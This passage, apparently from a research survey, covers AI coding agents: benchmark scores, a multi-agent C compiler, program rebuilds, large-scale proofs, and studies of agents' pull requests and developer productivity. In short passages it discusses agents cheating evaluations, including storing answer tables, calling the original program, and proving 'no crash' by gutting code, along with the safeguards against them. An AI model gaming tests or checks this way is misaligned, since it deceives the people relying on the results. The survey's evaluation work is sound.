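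The benchmark is useful because it catches faults like this one, which gradually make a program harder to maintain. It is also harsh, because a reviewer could point out the fault in one sentence and the agent could probably fix it in a minute, yet the patch scores no better than one that does nothing. Like METR's study, FrontierCode gives the agent no reviewer to respond to. Cognition does this on purpose, to test how well a model would do as an independent contributor.

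Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method and makes the tasks harder. They come from 55% more repositories and now include security fixes and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For instance, the instructions might describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent is supposed to fix the same bug in a neighboring part too. A criterion like that could have caught the gap in the .NET agent's Base64 fix.

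### How current models score

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest in its comparison. The other figures in the table are from Cognition's October launch.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
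| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The share of Fable 5.2's patches that a maintainer would merge is probably higher than its score of 49.1%. The score is the share of patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average fraction of the points those patches earn. No patch can earn more than full points, so at least 49.1% of all the patches must have cleared every blocker. If those patches earned 85% of the points on average, the share would be about 58%.

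The standard is also stricter in places than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding unusual cases that the original had missed. This fits METR's finding that maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged.

A FrontierCode score is still a prediction of what maintainers would decide, based on criteria that they wrote in advance and that a language model partly applies. Lu and colleagues report that the first version passed bad patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro did, but Cognition made that comparison itself. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily inspect them. The figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also come from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition sells a coding agent and trains SWE-2,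 one of the models in the table. There is little sign that the benchmark favors SWE-2, which ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

The new version separates the models much more clearly. The eight models that Cognition tested on both versions scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are now spread over 28 points. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows the same effect on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with long and very precise instructions. On version 2.1, SWE-2, the cheaper model, scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, 92.8% to 89.9%. On the much harder version 4, it scored far lower, 27.3% to 57.9%.

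Models can score closer together on tests run by the people who maintain a particular tool. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, gave 17 models 21 tasks, with three runs at each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of their 63 runs, or 92%. Kimi K3 succeeded in 90%, although it came last of the eight models in Cognition's October table. In a comparison of coding agents on the Kotlin programming language's website, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 came first with 75.3, while a much cheaper combination, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 67.7. For routine work in one framework or language, the choice of model may therefore matter less than the FrontierCode table suggests.

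All of these tasks start from code that already exists. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark with 34 much larger jobs. An agent may work on each for up to 20 hours. One job is to rewrite git, the program most software projects use to track their code's history, in a different programming language.

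## Whole programs and correctness proofs written by agents

A rewrite of git is easier to check than most jobs of its size because anyone can run the original and the new version on the same project and compare the results. Agents had a similar advantage in the largest projects that researchers reported in 2026: a C compiler, rebuilt versions of existing programs, and mathematical proofs about 123 software libraries. The agents worked for hours or weeks with little human direction, and automated checks could detect their mistakes at each step.

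### A C compiler by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Each agent worked on its own copy of a shared repository. Whenever a session ended, the harness started a new one with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, choose the next piece and keep going. No agent managed the others, and they couldn't message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, git's rules for combining changes forced the second to choose another.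 After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own work to the shared repository and deleted the text file. New sessions began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

The agents used existing compiler test suites to decide what to work on. While many tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. The work of compiling the Linux kernel couldn't be divided this way. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

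Carlini got around this with GCC, a long-established open-source compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took a further search.

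The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The agents generated 140 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, or about 1,400 for every line of the compiler. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the output was text that isn't in the final code, such as reasoning, tool calls and code that later sessions replaced.

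The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis and the video game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it can't yet replace GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux also needs 16-bit startup code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, so their compiler calls GCC for that part.

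The compiled programs are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations switched off, although Carlini assigned one agent to improve efficiency. A slow program can still give the right answers, so it passes most of the agents' tests. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

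Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more once agents automate coding. Carlini calls the quality of the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might produce. These are two people's impressions, and neither had to decide whether to maintain the code for years, as the maintainers in METR's merge study would have had to.

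The agents had no internet access, but the code of several C compilers, including GCC, is public, and Claude very probably saw some of it in training. The project is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-understood job than that they can design a new kind of program.

### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The 25 programs include compression and cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original on any input to see what it prints, but it has no internet access. The agent's program must print exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

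Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of the right answers. Epoch AI scores the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the code can't call that program for the difficult parts, the way the C compiler calls GCC. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The attempt technically failed, because a program counts as solved in MirrorCode only if every test passes, and the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which is fair because the failed test covers an unusual case in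 a rarely used command for editing dates.

Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, while METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6, the previous version, at roughly 12 hours. The comparison is loose, because one near-success doesn't establish a horizon and the 2 to 17 weeks are an estimate. But the gap is so large that the kind of task probably matters. An agent that can consult the original program never has to guess what the user wants, and it can catch a mistake before building on it. A generous budget also helps. Epoch AI says many benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, while one run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

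When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and runs the other 15 in two languages each, usually Go and the less common Ada, with three attempts of up to seven days. Its scores can't be compared with those from the original version.

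Agents could have benefited from remembering the original programs, which are open source, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI tested whether models had memorized the programs. Agents rebuilt several for which there was no sign of memorization and failed on some for which there was, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed. Asking for the program in Ada makes copying harder, but an agent could still translate code it remembered from another language.

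### Turning a test into a proof

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, but it has usually been too expensive for ordinary software. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, a 2025 summary, reports that the proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code.

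In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter much if the model sometimes writes nonsense, because a proof checker, a small program that examines every step, rejects invalid proofs and the agent has to try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

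Somebody still has to say exactly what the proof should prove. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing 123 such statements by reusing tests that the libraries already had. Many open-source projects use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. For this they write a fuzz harness, a short program that passes each input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

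1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory, because many such errors otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software combines that program with Theorem's mathematical description of how RISC-V processors and Linux behave, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
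3. Claude writes a proof in the language of the proof checker Rocq, and Rocq accepts or rejects it.

If Rocq accepts the proof, the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without misusing memory or failing any of the harness's own checks. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The 64-megabyte limit is adjustable, but raising it requires generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

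When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. It could have cheated by rewriting the program to do nothing, since such a program can't crash. The project therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change. The agents found hundreds of bugs, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) mentions a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for data) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

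Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long and that the total is around 180 million. People hardly need to read the proofs because the checker verifies them, but they have to trust the harness, the statement being proved, the description of the processor and operating system, the checker, and the computer it runs on.

### What the proofs leave out

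A proof covers only the way the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a piece of data, reads part of it and closes it. When a program asks for more data, the library mistakenly compares the request with the total length instead of the amount left. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, only 24 bytes remain after the first read, but the library allows the second because 40 is less than 64. The last 16 bytes it returns belong to something else. Reading data in pieces is normal, but the example's harness reads only once, so Claude could correctly prove that the harness never crashes and the library would still have the bug.

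Lim and colleagues also measured what share of each library's public functions the harnesses call. For 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the average was 22.1%. They had agents write broader harnesses that call functions in any order the documentation allows, and these reached 89.3%.

| Library | Used for | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the broader harness |
|---|---|---|---|
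| cgif | Writing GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |

These percentages are a rough guide, because a harness may call every function but in only one order, or call only a few functions that include the most important ones. Lim and colleagues have not yet proved anything about the broader harnesses. Such proofs are harder because they have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. But Lim and colleagues found new bugs when they used these harnesses for ordinary testing, which supports their criticism better than the percentages do.

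The choice of processor also limits what a proof covers, since a proof about a RISC-V program doesn't apply to the x86 version, which consists of different instructions. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to describe mathematically but far more widely used.

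All this makes the comparison with seL4 less dramatic than it first appears. The 20 person-years went into a proof that the kernel does what its specification says, which is a much stronger result than a proof that a library won't crash when a particular test uses it. Some harnesses also check other properties, such as whether decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the proof then covers those too. Anthropic and Theorem have shown that agents can write proofs on a scale that would have been impractical for people, but not that agents could quickly produce a proof like seL4's.

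### How much of the check people supplied

All of these projects still needed checking, but people had done much of that work beforehand. The C compiler depended on GCC and on test suites that others had written over many years. MirrorCode takes some of its tests from the original programs' test suites. The library proofs depend on harnesses that the projects' developers already maintained, and on Theorem's description of the processor and operating system.

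Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents, and says that most of his effort went into their environment. Long test reports used up the limited text a model can process, so he printed only a few lines of results and put the details in a file. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10%. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could notice when a change broke something, but the samples differed between agents, so together they still covered everything. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. He thinks the checks on the agents' work have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

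Stronger proofs need more human input. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported proofs of key security properties for the code behind the messaging app Signal. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications, which an agent wrote with human guidance. That is 0.4% of the total, but 26,000 lines are still difficult to get right. In a smaller project, described in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about liblzma, a compression library, while people kept authority over what the theorems stated.

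Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to specify and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the bug in the 64-byte example is the kind of problem they describe. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the words "formally verified", because verified systems can still have bugs.

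For now, long unattended jobs make most sense when the agent has an exact reference to match, as when it moves an old program to a new language. Lattner, in Willison's summary of his review, likewise names rewrites and translation as work that agents are taking over. A lesson plan has no original to match, and someone who wants a new program usually has only a description of it. The agent can write tests from that description, but if it has misunderstood the request, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding.

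## What happens to agents' pull requests in public software projects

People have a fair chance of noticing a misunderstanding like that in a public software project, where a maintainer decides whether to merge the agent's code and others then have to work with it. The records are public on GitHub, so researchers have followed tens of thousands of agents' pull requests up to the merge and for months afterward.

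### How researchers identify agents

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe the dataset behind most of this research. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, the work of five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Collection stopped on August 1, 2025. Most studies use a smaller set with fuller records, the 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. (GitHub users star a project to bookmark it, so the number of stars is a rough measure of popularity.)

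Researchers can identify agents' pull requests by the traces the agents leave. Devin has its own GitHub account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of work within a repository) whose names begin with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. Claude Code names Claude as a co-author. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used these traces to find 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects.

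Some pull requests attributed to agents are human work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a check of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent made the substantive changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person made them together in 22%, and a person made them in 6%.

The search also misses many pull requests with agent-written code, because developers can submit that code under their own names. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, looked for such cases in 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them changed infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. Barrak and colleagues call an agent "disclosed" if it opened the pull request or its signature appears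 in the description, and "silent" if only the individual commits (saved sets of changes) reveal it. Silent agents' pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. The disclosed ones stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month from June 2025, while the silent ones kept growing and reached roughly 7,000 in May 2026.

AIDev therefore covers the visible part of agents' work, which is a shrinking share of the total. Some of the "human" pull requests in the comparisons below probably also contain agents' code, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

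### Which pull requests projects merge

Ehsani and colleagues found an overall merge rate of 71%, but this mostly reflects Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests. Without Codex, the rate falls to 51%. The table shows how the merge rate varies by agent and task.

| Agent | Pull requests | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% | 83% |
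| Copilot | 4,970 | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% | 43% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 75% | 57% | 57% | 67% (3 cases) | 59% |

Across all agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Documentation probably ranks first because it can't break the program and a reviewer can judge it by reading it. Merge rates differed more between agents than between types of change. Projects merged a higher share of Codex's performance improvements than of Copilot's documentation changes.

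Merge rates may partly reflect when each product opens a pull request, so Codex did not necessarily write that much better code. If a product shows its user the finished change before anyone opens a pull request, the user can discard a bad attempt and it is never counted. A product that opens a pull request as soon as it starts work does not give its user that chance. Barrak and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. In their data, projects merged 87% of the Copilot pull requests in which a developer had submitted the agent's commits, and 70% of those that Copilot opened itself.

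Most of the unmerged pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled got no real attention, duplicated other work, or failed their builds or tests. Of the 562 still accessible, reviewers rejected only 34 (6%) mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete, and another 24 because the project didn't want the feature.

A pull request closed as a duplicate isn't always a failure. One maintainer closed a pull request because a later one had combined several related changes, so the work may well have been merged. Ignored pull requests are harder to interpret, because a maintainer who glances at poor code and moves on leaves the same record as one who never looks. Size probably affects whether a pull request is merged. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, and one reviewer complained, "This is a LOT to review". Each additional failed check was associated with 15% lower odds of a merge.

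Barrak and colleagues found the same lack of explanation in newer data. They estimate that 75% of the refused pull requests from disclosed agents had no stated reason, and that a maintainer had explicitly rejected only about 6% of them.

### Performance changes by agents and by people

Those merge rates have no human rate for comparison. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, provide one for changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful, the kind of work at which agents did worst. They repeated AIDev's collection procedure on the same 2,807 repositories up to June 1, 2026, whereas AIDev's own latest version ends in November 2025. They compared 1,130 agent pull requests with 1,130 from people, matched by the week of submission. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

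Agents and people used similar techniques, such as storing results to avoid computing them twice, and were about equally likely to offer some evidence that the change worked. People more often used benchmarks, timing the code before and after the change (57.2% against 46.1%), while agents more often argued from the code that it ought to be faster. That difference had disappeared by the end of the period.

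About half of the pull requests that offered evidence gave no performance figure, so only about 42% of all pull requests in each group reported one. Maintainers usually had to trust a claimed speed improvement without seeing a measurement.

### Trust, review and the choice of tasks

Maintainers may trust human contributors more readily than agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares performance fixes by agents and people in repositories that received both. Third parties approved agents' fixes less often, but projects merged approved fixes from agents and people at the same rate. In crewAI, a project for building teams of agents, a code deletion was merged under a human author's name, while the same deletion stalled at approval under a bot's. This is only one project, but code quality is unlikely to explain the difference because the code was the same.

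A merge doesn't guarantee that a person has examined the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI agents. So a person had a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' pull requests. The true share must be somewhat higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment. But AI wrote some of the reviews that appear to come from people. In crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account that begins "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents".

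Projects also differ in how readily they merge pull requests, and this can reverse a comparison between agents and people. In the infrastructure data, projects merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's, but developers used silent agents mostly in repositories that merge pull requests more readily. Those repositories merged 86.2% of people's pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Within the same repository, and allowing for size and date, projects merged silent agents' pull requests 4 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed agents' 10.4 points less often.

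Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure more often than people did (34% of pull requests against 21%) and extended existing infrastructure much less often. When Barrak and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, the gap in merge rates didn't change, so broad differences in task type can't explain it. They could not adjust for difficulty. A developer with two bugs to fix can give the agent the simpler one, and the data will record both as bug fixes.

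In a more direct comparison of the code, they paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period, and searched both for six signs of wasteful or poorly organized configuration, such as oversized servers. At least one sign appeared in 10.4% of the agent pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones. Agents therefore did about as well as people on these six signs, which cover only some of the faults a reviewer might care about.

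### Fixes and reverts after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. For 22.9% of the agents' merges, a later bug fix edited one of the same files. Many of these fixes were unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether each one corrected a fault that the earlier change had introduced. This reduced the share to 4.5%. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had confirmed were genuine.

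Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merges with people's over the same period, which ended on June 28, 2025. Of the agents' merges, 3.68% needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This result mostly reflects Codex and Devin, because the shared period included only four Cursor merges and no verified fix to a Copilot merge.

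The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged pull requests over the full period, and people opened 27.4%. "Same agent" means the same product, so a fix from any later run of Codex counts if Codex opened the original pull request. These figures are mildly encouraging for maintainers who worry about cleaning up after agents, but they don't show who noticed the fault or asked for the repair.

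*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used AIDev pull requests from nearly the same months and reported a result that seems to conflict with this one. It measured how often projects reverted, or undid, a change in the 90 days after merging it. Codex's rate was 6.1%, about half the human rate of 11.5%. The table shows both measures, with the human figure for fixes taken from the shorter shared period.

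| Author | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Codex's changes have the highest rate of fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. Projects fix changes they want to keep and revert those they don't, so Codex's changes may have had more small faults but fewer that made them worthless. Devin's revert rate was significantly higher than the human rate, while those of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were about the same as the human rate, so a claim about reverts of "agent code" depends on which agent dominates the sample.

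The revert figures also deserve less weight. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories that also had agents' work, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex merges come from other repositories, so this is not a comparison within projects. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most, and such a commit may undo somebody else's change to that file. That would help explain why the human rate is so high, when the .NET team reversed only 0.8% of the merged pull requests that its agent had not written. If people gave Codex work in files that change less often, its revert rate would look low even if its code were no better. The evidence that agents' merges needed more fixes is stronger, though the lower end of its interval is not far from no difference.

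### How long the code stays unchanged

Other researchers measure churn, which counts every later change to the code, whatever the reason. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 110,000 pull requests, including some by Jules, and concluded that agents' contributions go through more churn than human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, after a median of 3 days, and 4.1% of those that people had added, after a median of 34 days. Part of the reason may be that agents did a lot of work on tests and documentation, which change quickly anyway.

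In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) found that some agents' code lasted longer than human code. They took pull requests from before August 2025 and tracked every added line until the end of that year. By then, projects had changed 34.5% of the human lines, 24.4% of Codex's and 22.5% of Copilot's. Devin's lines lasted about as long as human lines in the same repository.

With a third author, they then reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 different ways to see how much such results depend on the method. Some choices that sound trivial mattered, such as whether to include folders of generated code or code copied from other projects. These folders held about a third of the human lines but under 4% of the agents'. Because an update to such a folder replaces every line at once, including these folders raised the share of changed human lines from 30% to 50%, which would make agents'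 code look far more durable than it is.

Whether Devin's code appears to change sooner than human code also depends on whether the analysis treats lines as independent. If someone reorganizes a file and changes 1,000 lines, that is one decision, but an analysis that treats lines as independent counts it as 1,000 pieces of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues analyzed the data this way, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did, no more than chance would produce. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot in this sample, lasted about as long as human code or longer in almost every version of the analysis.

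Popescu and colleagues' method could produce higher churn figures in a similar way. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu's team took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether all its added lines were still unchanged up to three weeks later. A commit fails this check if even one line is edited, so a commit that adds more lines has more chances to fail. Three weeks is also too short to detect what Rahman and Shihab found, since the agent-written and human-written lines in their study changed at the same rate for the first 14 days and diverged only later.

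How long code survives unchanged is a poor measure of its quality. A line may stay the same for months because it works, or because nobody uses that part of the program. Researchers can learn more from the reason for a change, if they can establish it.

### What newer data show

Most of these pull requests date from before August 2025, and the models behind the agents have improved a great deal since then. The merge and revert rates in the tables above show how early agents did in public projects and are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

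Later samples don't show a large general rise in acceptance. Peng and colleagues found an acceptance rate of 54.4% for performance work up to June 2026, almost the same as the 55% in AIDev a year earlier. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues followed until November 2025, maintainers merged 69% of Copilot's closed pull requests. That figure isn't comparable with the 43% in AIDev because it leaves out pull requests that were still open. Developers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold the merge rate down.

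The best newer evidence on what happens to agents' code after it is merged comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026). Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified agents from the commits, so they also caught some of the agent-written code that developers submit under their own names. Projects changed agents' lines about as often as human lines overall, but made corrective changes to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. People made more than half of those fixes to agents' code.

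This result agrees with the 1.62 odds ratio from 2025, though it comes from different repositories and a different method, so it is more believable that agents' code needs somewhat more repair. The question isn't settled, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from each group and found that the agents' pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs, and perhaps less likely.

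Xia and Miller's result also depends on correctly sorting commits into bug fixes and other work, mostly by their messages. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the outcome varied with the sorting method. In their earlier study, sorting went wrong because a simple search for the keyword `auth` also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of changes classed as preventive maintenance to 30% for agents' code, against 19% for human code.

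The older and newer studies have different results on security. Kraishan searched added code in three programming languages for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the program, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times as long as anyone else's. Per line, Kraishan found hardly any difference between agents and people. Xia and Miller ran a dedicated security scanner on each commit and got 14% more warnings per line of source code from agents than from people, and 51% more of the most serious kind. This doesn't necessarily mean agents have become less careful, because the studies differ in their tools, projects and units. Xia and Miller's figures are the better guide to recent work, though a scanner's warnings include false alarms.

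The results varied greatly between projects. Xia and Miller tested six project features that might explain the variation, including technical debt and the number of contributors, but together the six accounted for only 6% of it. The clearest was the share of pull requests that a project merges without any review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the rate at which agents' lines changed, relative to the rate for human lines, was about 6% higher.

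## Whether agents make developers and software firms faster

Public projects record what happened to a change, but not how many hours people spent on it. To find out whether agents save time, researchers have to time people working with and without them, or compare companies' output before and after they adopted agents. METR has tried the first approach three times, and each attempt had a different problem.

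### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial still matters for its method and for what it showed about how well developers judge their own speed.

Sixteen developers took part, each working on an open-source project to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects were large (about 1.1 million lines of code) and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool. Most used Cursor, a code editor that includes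 a chat assistant and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers reported their hours, including any time they spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because they had described every job before the coin flip, AI couldn't appear to help merely by producing longer code or by splitting one job into three pull requests. METR expressed the result as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

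A negative S means that people finished sooner with AI. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, so a job that would have taken two hours took about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would have reduced that job to 1 hour 36 minutes. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

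The slowdown was not a firm general result. Its 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. People who know a large program well may also gain the least from help with it. METR examined 20 possible explanations, found evidence that five of them contributed, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The error in the developers' own estimates is harder to dismiss, because experienced people were judging work they had just done and were still off by 39 percentage points. Surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them therefore deserve a lot of caution.

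### A second trial that developers didn't want to join

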